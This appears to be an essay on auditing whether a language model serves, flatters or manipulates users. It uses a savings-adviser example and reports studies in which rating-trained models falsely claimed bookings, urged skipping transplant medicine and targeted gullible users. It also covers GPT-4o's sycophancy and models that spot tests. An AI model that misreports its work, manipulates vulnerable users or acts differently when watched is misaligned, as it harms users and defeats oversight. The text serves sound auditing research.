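In their simulated workplaces, the model rarely took harmful actions, mostly because it reached neither choice and much less because it refused. Similarly, if the savings adviser makes fewer recommendations after a guarantee, the auditor should count replies that send the fact sheet separately from replies that only ask what the strange arrangement means.

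Asking a model what it prefers is a poor substitute for these tests. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and found that each model's choices were very consistent. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know about the promises favoured the texts written for a preferred outcome only 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement, whereas a direct appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them. The promises did have some effect, since the models tended to write worse when winning would fund something harmful. So if the adviser says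 it cares more about savers than about commission, that is weak evidence of what it works for.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates a model's preference for a false statement from its sensitivity to how useful it would be to mislead someone. In experiments with guessing games and stock trading, whether a model preferred to deceive the other party could change with what that party already knew. Such knowledge can come close to guaranteeing the outcome, because a lie gains nothing if the listener already believes it or cannot believe it. However, some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism that would have made it deceptive.

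Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

A model scores 2/3 if it builds towers 17 cm high when random choices would give 15 cm and full use of its measuring skill would give 18 cm. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025, all now old, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. The score measures how hard a model tries to reach a known goal, so it can't be used to find an unknown one. But it matters for the guarantee test, because a model that was making little effort to begin with has little effort to withdraw when the outcome is secure. Such a model also falls short of the optimal behaviour that Ward and colleagues'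 proof assumes.

None of these experiments guarantees an outcome to test why a model uses its representation of the user's goal, and no published study appears to have done so.

### Guaranteeing an outcome inside the model

Ward and colleagues intervened on GPT-4 only through sentences in the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily treat a described situation as an instruction to role-play, so it is hard to know whether such a sentence has changed what the model believes. Editing the model's activations could avoid this problem, but the auditor would need to edit something other than the model's representation of the user's goal.

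The edit would have to make the model's forecast of an outcome, such as the saver's approval, equally high for every reply the model might give. If the edit raised the forecast only for the reply the model already favoured, the model would have even more reason to give that reply. To check that the forecasts are equally high, the auditor could start the model on a recommendation and then on the fact sheet, and probe the forecast in both cases. The edit would also have to leave the forecasts of fit and commission unchanged, which may be as hard as confining Holmov and colleagues' edits to one attribute of the user.

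*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses activation patching to set variables inside a model. An auditor could use the same method to copy the relevant activations from a prompt in which approval is secure to one in which it is not. If the adviser is flattering the saver, the copied activations should make it send the fact sheet. They might also carry over any role-play or suspicion that the first prompt caused, so the auditor should repeat the test with the guarantee worded in several ways.

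Finding the relevant activations may be the hardest part. When Arghal and colleagues patched their grid agent, its moves changed only if they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Replacing everything the model has computed about a description is nearly the same as changing the description, so such a patch would have little advantage over a new prompt.

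Training on ratings could also teach a model to agree with users without ever predicting how they will react, much as people can keep up a habit that no longer achieves anything. There would then be no forecast of approval to edit, and guaranteeing approval in the prompt or in the activations would not change the model's behavior. By Ward and colleagues' definition, such a model does not intend to win approval, but it would still tell the mistaken saver that the share fund is safe.

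## Changing whether the user can judge or reward the answer

An auditor can also stop approval from mattering by removing the rating button, so that no reply can earn a good rating. Many real conversations end without a rating, so a model has less reason to treat this setup as role-play than one that promises the saver will approve of whatever the adviser writes.

In this *audience test*, the auditor keeps the user's goal and the relevant facts the same but varies whether the user will rate the answer, whether they can check it, or how easily they are swayed.

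### Rating and checking in the savings example

Suppose the broker earns a commission only on the share fund, and every version of the adviser tells the truth unless a falsehood would gain it more. A saver who likes the fund asks whether it has ever lost value over a full year, and it has done so twice. The flattering adviser would gain by saying no because the saver hopes to hear that, and the manipulating adviser would gain because a reassured saver is more likely to buy. But if the fund's record is on the saver's screen, a false answer will lose the adviser both the approval and the sale.

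| Saver can check | Saver will rate | Serving | Flattering | Manipulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Truth | Truth | Truth |
| Yes | No | Truth | Truth | Truth |
| No | Yes | Truth | Falsehood | Falsehood |
| No | No | Truth | Truth | Falsehood |

All three versions tell the truth to savers who can check, so an auditor who asks only easily checked questions learns nothing about the motive. An adviser that gives false answers only to savers who can't check is not serving them, but it could be flattering or manipulating them. Taking away the rating separates these two, because the manipulating adviser can still use false answers to make a sale.

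Real advisers would give less tidy results. Suppose an adviser gives the false answer to 2 percent of savers who can check it, 60 percent of those who can't check it but will rate it, and 25 percent of those who can't check it and won't rate it. The rating then accounts for 35 of the 60 percentage points. The other 25 need another explanation, such as the commission or a habit the adviser formed when every answer was rated.

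A user can also approve of an answer without rating it. Removing the rating button exposes an adviser motivated by ratings, but one motivated by approval would still try to please the user. To test for that motive, the auditor must keep the user from forming any opinion of the answer. For example, the adviser could pick a product for an automatic savings plan whose owner will never learn that there was a choice. An adviser motivated by approval would then have no reason to pick the share fund for a cautious saver who thinks it is a good choice.

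We learn less about which of the two bad motives is present by changing how easily the saver is swayed. A manipulating adviser gains most by pressuring people who believe what they hear, much as the assistants with operator goals exploited customers' money worries. But a flattering adviser may also give such people worse answers if they will approve of those answers. An adviser motivated to serve the saver has no reason to do either.

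### Honest reasons to answer differently

An adviser motivated to serve users would give them all the same substance, but not necessarily in the same words. A saver who can't look up the fund's record also needs to be told where the figures come from, how certain they are, and who else could confirm them. A doctor says more about side effects to a patient than to a colleague for the same reason. An adviser that expects no reply might explain more, since it won't find out what the saver misunderstood. If a saver is easily swayed, the adviser might put the risks first and advise waiting a day before deciding.

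As with the mistaken savers, the auditor should decide beforehand what the reply must say, and this time also what it must not claim. The auditor should then check whether the other changes in the reply make the adviser easier or harder to catch out. For example, a longer reply might help the saver check the advice by telling them where to find the annual report, whereas another reply might tell them not to bother looking.

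It also matters how the auditor makes checking impossible. A retired accountant and a saver who has never owned a share differ in what they need to be told as well as in what they can verify. A cleaner test keeps the same saver and takes the fund's website offline for the day. Even then, if the model treats the conversation as a likely audit, it may answer as if someone will check everything it writes.

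### Helping a stranger when it is easy to leave

Social psychologists have used this kind of test for more than forty years to find out whether people ever help others for the others' sake. In-Mind's article *Altruism* explains the logic with the example of a student who shows interest in a course, perhaps to get a better grade. If the interest continues after the grades are in, the grade was not what the student ultimately wanted.

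The best-known experiment is by Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes it in detail. Students watched a scripted recording that they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while working on a task. After two trials, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each watching student whether they would take her place.

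The researchers varied whether students who refused would have to watch eight more trials or could go home. They also varied how similar Elaine seemed to the students. Some had read a questionnaire in which her values and interests closely matched their own, which tends to increase empathy, while others had read one in which hers were very different from theirs.

If people help only to end their own discomfort at seeing someone suffer, they should help less when they can easily leave, however much empathy they feel. If empathy makes them want Elaine to stop suffering, those who feel it should help just as readily when leaving is easy, because leaving would not end her suffering. The results fitted the second prediction, as an easy exit reduced helping among students with low empathy but not among those with high empathy.

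Batson and his colleagues ran six experiments of this kind, and one gave a different result. When they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those with high empathy helped less if they could leave. These students may still have wanted to help Elaine but feared the pain more. Similarly, a model that serves users somewhat less when nobody is checking might have a real but weak motive to serve them.

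The main objection, from psychologists who defended an egoistic explanation, was that students might keep thinking about Elaine after leaving the room. Students with high empathy might expect to still feel bad about her at home. Helping would then still be the best way to relieve their own distress, and both theories would predict the same result. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how easy people thought it would be to stop thinking about the victim. Empathy still went with more helping when people thought this would be easy, which counts against the objection in situations like Batson's.

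An experiment by Fultz and colleagues (1986) is even closer to the audience test. Students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student, and were then unexpectedly asked whether they would spend time with her. In one condition, sealed envelopes and anonymous questionnaires meant that nobody would know if they declined, and Janet would never learn that anyone had been asked. In the other, both Janet and the experimenter would know. In both conditions, students instructed to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than the other students did, so fear of other people's disapproval does not explain their extra help.

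These experiments still leave room for doubt because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, envelopes can't hide a decision from God, and many people believe that God punishes those who refuse to help. A chatbot's developers have a similar difficulty if training has taught it to expect a score for every conversation, since it would still expect one after they removed the button from the screen.

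People might also help without any goal. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) argue that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping brought rewards in the past, and continue when no reward is on offer. Others may be following a social norm. So when a behaviour continues without an audience, we can rule out the audience's reaction as its purpose, but we can't conclude that the purpose was to benefit the other person. A chatbot that flatters as much without ratings as with them may likewise be acting out of habit.

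Many of the studies used few participants. A larger study by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018), with 680 people online, confirmed that empathy increases helping. This is weaker evidence of altruism than the pattern of helping with and without an easy exit, because an egoist who finds empathy unpleasant would also help more.

### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

The most relevant experiment on language models created a motive to please users and then looked at which users this harmed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and decided how they would rate each reply.

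The training was a simple form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, picked out those with the best and worst ratings, and adjusted the model towards the best and away from the worst. An earlier version of the study, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), describes about 30 kinds of situation and 128,000 starting points for conversations across four settings.

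| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting what the user is tempted to do | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking | Reporting success, or not mentioning a failure | To claim bookings that never happened |
| Advice on an action | The user takes a harmful step and enjoys it at first | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the opinion the question implies | To endorse extreme views |

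Before training, the model behaved properly except in some of its advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The trained model suggested taking a break. When the patient said they had skipped the dose and felt free, the model congratulated them.

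The booking setting corresponds to the table row where the user rates the answer but can't check it. The model had a booking tool that always returned an error only the model could see. One user asked for a reservation for two at a rooftop restaurant on an anniversary. The tool returned a message that the reservation system was down, with an instruction not to give false information. The trained model said it had made the reservation. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned an error, so lying earned better ratings from users, who wouldn't discover the lie until they arrived at the restaurant.

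However, users in this setting could never see the error, so we can't tell whether the model would have told the truth to someone who could. The lies are consistent with a model that takes advantage of users who can't check, but also with one that had learned to announce success after every booking attempt.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by having another language model discard harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from learning to lie about success, but the model learned to talk people out of booking. One user was considering a weekend pass to a film festival and worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the model trained with the filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. An auditor who checked only for false statements would not flag this reply.

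The filter acted during training, and the training process selected the new behaviour. This result therefore doesn't show the kind of compensation that Powers looked for, because it doesn't show that the model itself found a new way to a good rating once the old one was blocked. To show that the trained model pursues ratings, someone would have to block its usual method after training and see whether it finds another.

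### Harm aimed at the users who can be swayed

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take heroin, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population in which only some users would reward such replies. The model could read a short history of each user, which contained clues to their character. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward harmful replies, the model learned to give those users harmful advice and to treat everyone else properly.

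The researchers illustrate this with two versions of a user called Mateo, who shouts at his kitchen staff, snaps at his wife, and writes that he needs to control his anger. Both versions send the same message, but the history describes one Mateo as independent and the other as gullible. The trained model praises the independent Mateo for recognising the harm he is doing and offers to help him find its causes. It tells the gullible Mateo that his staff and family are weak and that he needs to show them who is in charge.

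This edits the user model through the text the model reads, and the reply changes, so the model causally uses what it can infer about Mateo's character. Both Mateos want to control their anger, but the model helps one and works against the other. A motive to serve rules out this result, because the substance of the help changes with how easily the user is swayed while his goal stays the same. An auditor who knew only that the model used the inference would have to count this as a success for personalisation.

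This behavior is harder to classify as flattery or manipulation, because training rewarded only ratings. In therapy talk, the model mostly tells gullible people what they will like to hear. In the booking and advice settings, it also manipulates people for approval, steering them towards things they hadn't decided on, such as skipping medicine or dropping a trip, because they will later give better ratings. The savings example separates the two motives by giving the manipulating adviser a commission, but an adviser who wants only approval can also manipulate people to get it.

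In further tests with half the users swayable, Williams and colleagues found signs that the model could learn similar targeting without an explicit label such as "gullible". It could do so from arbitrary traits, from subtle differences in the opening message, or from the user's second message alone, though in some of these cases it was somewhat worse at telling the groups apart. Training on paid raters gives a model less opportunity for this, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate it. Without that information, it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

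### Why the usual scores barely moved

The researchers gave their models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, 2 percent of users swayable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, all users swayable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
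| Therapy talk, all users swayable, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that harmed 2 percent of its users scored about the same as the original because the tests don't contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. If 2 percent of users are swayable, and a model gives bad advice to 90 percent of them and to nobody else, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 18 bad replies. A test made up of questions from strangers, with no history attached, might produce none. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off, except that nobody planted this one.

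The last row of the table is more worrying. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training gave the model better scores than it started with, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. This kind of safety training is common, so a developer could easily end up with a model that looks safer on standard tests but treats easily swayed users no better.

Asking a second language model to look for harm caught open encouragement fairly well, but often missed the subtler behaviour in bookings and advice. It also worked only on conversations like those in training, which outside auditors may not have. The audience test doesn't require such conversations. Changing the user's described character while keeping the request the same would have directly revealed the difference between the two Mateos, if the auditor had thought to vary gullibility.

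The models' own accounts of their reasons were not much help in identifying their motives. When the researchers gave trained models a private space to reason in, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it consisted of arguments that the rewarded action was the right thing to do. A model could therefore harm a user to get a good rating even when its written reasoning presents the advice as good for the user.

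This is a constructed case, in which the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, and some of those users responded in ways few real people would. The researchers argue that this matters less than it seems, because training can target such users even if they are a small minority. That is a fair reply for therapy talk, where they tested it. In the booking setting, they relied on a weakness that all users share, since no user can see an error that only the software receives.

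### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A milder case occurred in a commercial product. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

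The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the ratings, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

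OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as the scores in the experiment. The update did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those used at the release stage tested specifically for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but a trial that measures whether people like a model can't show that it has become sycophantic. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI went ahead anyway because users had responded well.

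The episode is good evidence that real ratings can push a widely used model towards pleasing people, which the simulated users could not establish. It is weaker evidence about targeting. OpenAI reported that memory of the user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. It did not report whether the model flattered less in conversations that nobody would rate. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the model was seeking approval or had picked up an agreeable manner from training that rewarded it.

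The booking assistant would suit this comparison because researchers can easily check whether a booking went through. They could show the error message to half the users and, in an independently chosen half of the conversations, tell the model that the user will not rate the answer. A model that lies only when the user will rate the answer and can't see the error is probably trying to get a good rating. One that lies to everyone has more likely learned a habit. If the model lies whenever the user can't see the error, rated or not, the result is harder to interpret. Every conversation in its training ended with a rating, so it may still expect one after being told otherwise.

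## What can make these tests mislead

In each of the tests with mistaken savers, a one-sided commission, a guaranteed outcome and a missing audience, the auditor changes something and infers a motive from how the reply changes. The inference can fail because the auditor's change also affected something else, because the adviser has no settled motive, because its motive is different in other conversations, or because it recognised the test.

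### Edits that change too much or the wrong thing

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along directions for about 50 behaviours, such as taking the initiative. A separate language model scored the replies on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, and the typical side effect moved a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Much of the pattern came from a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies.

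Suppose the auditor steers the adviser's estimate of a saver's goal from safety to growth, and the adviser then recommends the share fund instead of the deposit. If the edit also made the adviser's replies more elaborate, the adviser may have recommended the fund just because it discussed more products. A sign of this would be that the same edit also changes replies where the saver's goal is irrelevant, such as instructions for resetting a password.

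Researchers often compare an edit with a random one of the same size. This is a weak test, because random directions moved Ong and colleagues' scores by only about 0.007 points. For a stricter test, the auditor could steer the adviser equally strongly on an unrelated variable, such as whether the saver prefers email or phone calls. If the goal edit changes the recommendation in 60 percent of conversations and this matched edit changes it in 25 percent, only the difference of about 35 percentage points is evidence that the adviser uses the goal.

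The auditor can't replace this control by checking that the two directions have low similarity. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, the similarity between directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. Two directions have the same similarity in either order, but the side effects often depend on which one is used for steering. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies admit more uncertainty, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough.

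An edit can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 along a direction that, at the start of a conversation, made it more likely to answer yes to factual questions. After a long role-play about chakras, in which the assistant ended up describing itself as a god, the same steering made the model more likely to answer no. After a long conversation about consciousness, it still made yes answers more likely. The researchers tried few conversations, so it is unclear how often such reversals happen.

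They also found that, after the chakra conversation, a probe for whether an answer was factual gave reversed readings on questions about chakras but still worked on general science questions. An auditor who checks a probe for savers' goals halfway through a conversation should therefore test it on the subject under discussion. These changes were weak or absent in the smallest Gemma model they tested, so methods that work in small models may be less reliable in large ones.

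Editing in both directions helps expose such problems. If steering towards growth makes the adviser favour the fund, steering towards safety should make it favour the deposit. If it favours the fund both times, the edits are probably disturbing it in some general way. The auditor should also repeat both edits early and late in the conversation.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a known pattern in human risk-taking. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, than after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished paper outcomes from settled ones, including in prompts written by another model. They then steered the model both ways along this direction while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

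The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose by about 15 francs with strong steering towards "settled", but it also rose by about 12 francs with steering towards "paper". Without steering, prompts with a stronger "settled" signal were associated with larger wagers. That association nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for other differences between the prompts, such as their subject and the amounts involved.

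This result does not show that the model ignores whether a loss is settled. Walsh and Barkett also asked it to classify each outcome as paper or settled, and steering barely changed those answers either, so steering may have failed to change what the model took the situation to be. This check used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice. An auditor who steers an adviser's representation of a saver's goal and sees no change in the recommendation should likewise check whether the adviser's answers about what the saver wants have changed. Even when steering an assumption about the user changes the reply, it may do so through something other than that assumption.

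In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, changing the wording of the prompt affected answers, although that result pools several models. A text edit also has side effects. For example, a saver who writes that they want growth may also seem younger or richer. An activation edit probably has different side effects, so it is useful to make both edits and compare the results.

| Edit to activations | Edit to the message | Likely explanation |
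|---|---|---|
| Changes the recommendation as expected | Changes it as expected | The adviser uses the saver's goal |
| No change | Changes it as expected | The activation edit missed what the adviser uses, or the wording works by another route |
| Changes it as expected | No change | The activation edit has side effects or is stronger than any real message |
| Changes it the wrong way | Changes it as expected | The direction has a different meaning at this point in the conversation |

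Only the top row gives the auditor a sound basis for going on to ask about motive.

### Whether there is a motive to find

Even a clean edit can't reveal a motive that the adviser doesn't have. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives one reason to doubt that language models have stable motives. It describes the assistant as a character that the model enacts. By learning to predict text, a model learns to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear in it. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character.

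Part of the evidence for the persona account is that training a model on one behaviour can change others. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests can also start expressing a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. On the persona account, writing insecure code unprompted suggests that the Assistant is malicious, while writing it on request suggests only that the Assistant follows instructions.

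If this account is right, the claim that an adviser serves its users describes a character, and would hold for as long as the model enacts that character. Lampinen and colleagues had a model process a script in which two AIs argued about whether they were conscious. What the model represented as factual switched back and forth depending on which side it was speaking for. Similarly, an auditor who tested the savings adviser while it was playing an eager salesperson might learn only about that character.

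Marks and colleagues also consider whether something outside the character could have a goal. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to pick whichever character would most engage the current user, even though none of the characters cares about engagement. A savings adviser could similarly switch between a cautious planner and an enthusiastic fund manager, depending on which would sell more. Both characters might sincerely believe their advice, even though the system chose between them to increase sales. The auditor could detect this by comparing recommendations across savers, but not by looking for bad intentions in either character.

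Such a selection mechanism might only match patterns in the user's message, without representing the sale. In that case, the guarantee test would miss it, just as it would miss a habit of agreeing with users.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the persona account explains models' behaviour. In one of their experiments, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will get a probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The user's message breaks off just before the result. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before assistant training, the model usually showed little preference. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing, although the researchers think several explanations are possible.

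A model may have a preference of this kind and still not work for it. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when winning would fund an outcome they preferred, and they checked several other explanations for this result. Larger differences in preference didn't produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. Even when winning would save 1,000 lives, the models did no better than when nothing was at stake.

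The result is better evidence about writing than about advice, because a preference could affect which product a model recommends without affecting how well it writes. The study also left out the most advanced models available at the time.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models to rate their motivation for about 1,300 short tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks and tended to choose the one they had rated higher. Another language model scored the quality of the work and the effort it showed. Ratings given before a task correlated with quality at 0.33 and with effort at 0.31, while ratings given afterward correlated at 0.41 and 0.44.

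These correlations compare different tasks, so they may partly reflect what the models are good at. A model that can't count to a billion may report little motivation to try and also do it badly. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what success would bring, which is closer to a test of motive. Nahum and colleagues got less clear results when they varied the incentives. The promise of a $1,000 reward raised reported motivation, but encouraging prompts improved the work only for some models. Discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort, though telling a model there is "no point in trying hard" is close to instructing it not to try.

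The two studies also imply different readings of the claim that the adviser serves its users. Nahum and colleagues treat motivation as a pattern in behaviour, so the claim would mean that the adviser's reports, choices and effort are consistent with one another, whatever is happening inside it. If Zhou and Ackerman's result extends to advice, the adviser might not be pursuing any outcome, and "serving" would only describe the replies it usually gives.

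The auditor can reword the cases or give the adviser a different name. If the adviser's apparent motive then changes, it may not have a stable one. A more demanding check is to infer a motive from half of the evidence and use it to predict the rest. For example, if an adviser agrees with mistaken savers, apparently to flatter them, it should agree less when they can't form an opinion of its reply. If such predictions are no more accurate than guesses, the auditor has not found a motive.

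### Motives that mix or depend on the context

If an adviser has mixed motives, the balance between them could depend on what is at stake. Suppose it again gives weight w₁ to fit and w₃ to each unit of commission, but now only the share fund pays a commission, of size c, and savers buy whatever the adviser recommends. The adviser pushes the fund on cautious savers if

w₃ × c > w₁

If w₁ is 6 and w₃ is 2, the adviser manipulates its users once the commission exceeds 3. An auditor who tests it with a commission of 2 sees it serve its users, while one who tests it at 4 sees it manipulate them. Both observations are correct, but neither shows how the adviser behaves at every commission.

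The auditor can find the tipping point by raising the commission in steps. If the adviser gives in at about the same point with every kind of saver, it is probably weighing the same two motives each time. If it gives in at once on pensions but never on holiday savings, its motives probably depend on the subject. An average over all the conversations would hide this difference.

Choosing which contexts to test is difficult. Marks and colleagues cite research in which emotional conversations moved a model's activations away from the region associated with the Assistant, and its behaviour became less like the Assistant's. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues reported appeared only after a particular kind of conversation. Both results suggest testing long and emotional conversations as well as short requests for advice.

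Random sampling of real conversations would include some unexpected contexts, but could miss rare ones. If the adviser manipulates users in a context that makes up 1 percent of its conversations, the chance that 300 randomly chosen conversations include none of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

For a context that makes up 0.1 percent of conversations, the chance is about 74 percent. A finding about motive therefore holds for the subjects, stakes and conversation lengths the auditor sampled. Extending it to other kinds of conversation requires a reason to think the adviser treats them the same way.

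### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may act as if it were motivated to serve the user, however it behaves with real users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a model given one transcript of each kind would pick out the test roughly 76 to 89 percent of the time. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

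These figures measure what models can do when asked. They don't show how often a model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested, or whether it then behaves differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls recognition of a test "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", but also cites a finding that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do.

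A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts in all six open models they studied. Yet on a test of honesty, at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had noticed the test. The probes may have picked up differences in subject and style between the two sets of prompts, so they don't prove that the models recognised the tests. But if the adviser did recognise a test, an auditor who searches its replies for remarks about being tested could easily miss that.

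Recognition limits every behavioural signature because it makes different motives predict the same replies. When a cautious saver wrongly believed in the share fund, a serving adviser recommended the deposit with probability 0.9 and a manipulating one with probability 0.1. That recommendation multiplied the odds of serving against manipulating by 9. Now suppose that a manipulating adviser recognises the test with probability r, and then behaves exactly as a serving one would. It recommends the deposit with probability

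0.9r + 0.1(1 − r)

If r is one half, this comes to 0.5, and the recommendation multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If r is 1, the odds don't change, just as they didn't when the auditor edited G.

Repeating the test may not help much. Suppose the adviser recognises either the whole series of tests or none of it, and r is the probability that it recognises the series. Then even a perfect record can multiply the odds that the adviser has a motive to serve the user by at most 1/r, which is 2 when r is one half. Once the evidence is close to that limit, further repetitions add almost nothing, and the auditor needs a test that the adviser is less likely to recognise.

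A flattering adviser that recognises a test may behave well to please the auditor, even if the saver can't rate it.

Bad behaviour during a test can mislead too. A model may manipulate an imaginary saver because it has detected that nobody will lose any money. It seems especially likely to detect this in the guarantee test, since few real brokers promise to correct a customer's investment later without telling them.

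One sign that the adviser recognises tests is that it behaves differently depending on how artificial a case looks. The auditor could write each case in several versions, from an obvious exam question to a rambling message with spelling mistakes, and have other people or models rate how much each resembles a test. If the adviser serves savers less well in the more realistic versions, its good results on the others are poor evidence about its motive.

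With the users' permission, the auditor can also take real conversations, change one sentence in each, and have the adviser write the next reply. The earlier replies should come from the same adviser, because Li and colleagues found that which model had written a transcript affected how much the transcript looked like a test, even after up to nine of the most recent messages were replaced.

An auditor with access to the adviser's activations could try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. They knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained the difference into the model. An auditor who doesn't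 know how the adviser treats real savers would have to check that the edit had suppressed recognition without changing the advice in some other way.

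## Combining the results into a judgement about motive

Suppose the auditor has edited G successfully, checked the edit for side effects, and runs all four tests on the savings adviser. Each test includes savers who want safety and savers who want growth. In the commission and ratings tests, the savers know which product fits them. The broker earns the same commission on both products except in the commission test, where only the share fund pays commission.

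The adviser may have one of the three motives, or it may be following a fixed habit, such as recommending products by age.

| Version | Mistaken savers | Only the fund pays commission | Outcomes guaranteed in turn | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | Follows the goal | Follows the goal | Sends fact sheet once the saver's need is secure | Still follows the goal |
| Flattering | Follows the mistaken belief | Follows the goal | Sends fact sheet once approval is secure | Stops following the goal |
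| Manipulating | Follows the mistaken belief | Pushes the fund, with an argument to suit the saver | Sends fact sheet once the commission is secure | Still follows the goal |
| Fixed habit | Ignores goal and belief | Ignores the goal | Always recommends | Ignores the goal |
| *Pairs the test cannot separate* | *Flattering and manipulating* | *Serving and flattering* | *None, or all if the adviser doesn't believe the guarantee* | *Serving and manipulating* |

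The tests with mistaken savers, one-sided commission and missing ratings each fail to distinguish a different pair of the three motives. In principle, the guarantee test distinguishes all four versions of the adviser. But an adviser that treats the guarantee as role-play will keep recommending regardless of its motive, so it will look as if it acts from habit.

### The audit in numbers

The auditor starts from the probabilities after the successful edit to G and assigns to fixed habit the probability that the adviser ignores the user's goal. This is a rough simplification, because a habit can also depend on the user's goal. An adviser might have learned to recommend deposits whenever G is safety, without working towards any outcome. Editing G would then change its recommendation as reliably as it would for an adviser that aims to serve the user. Redwood Research lists something similar, "kludges"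 of motivations that together produce well-adapted behaviour, among the main possibilities for what drives an AI system.

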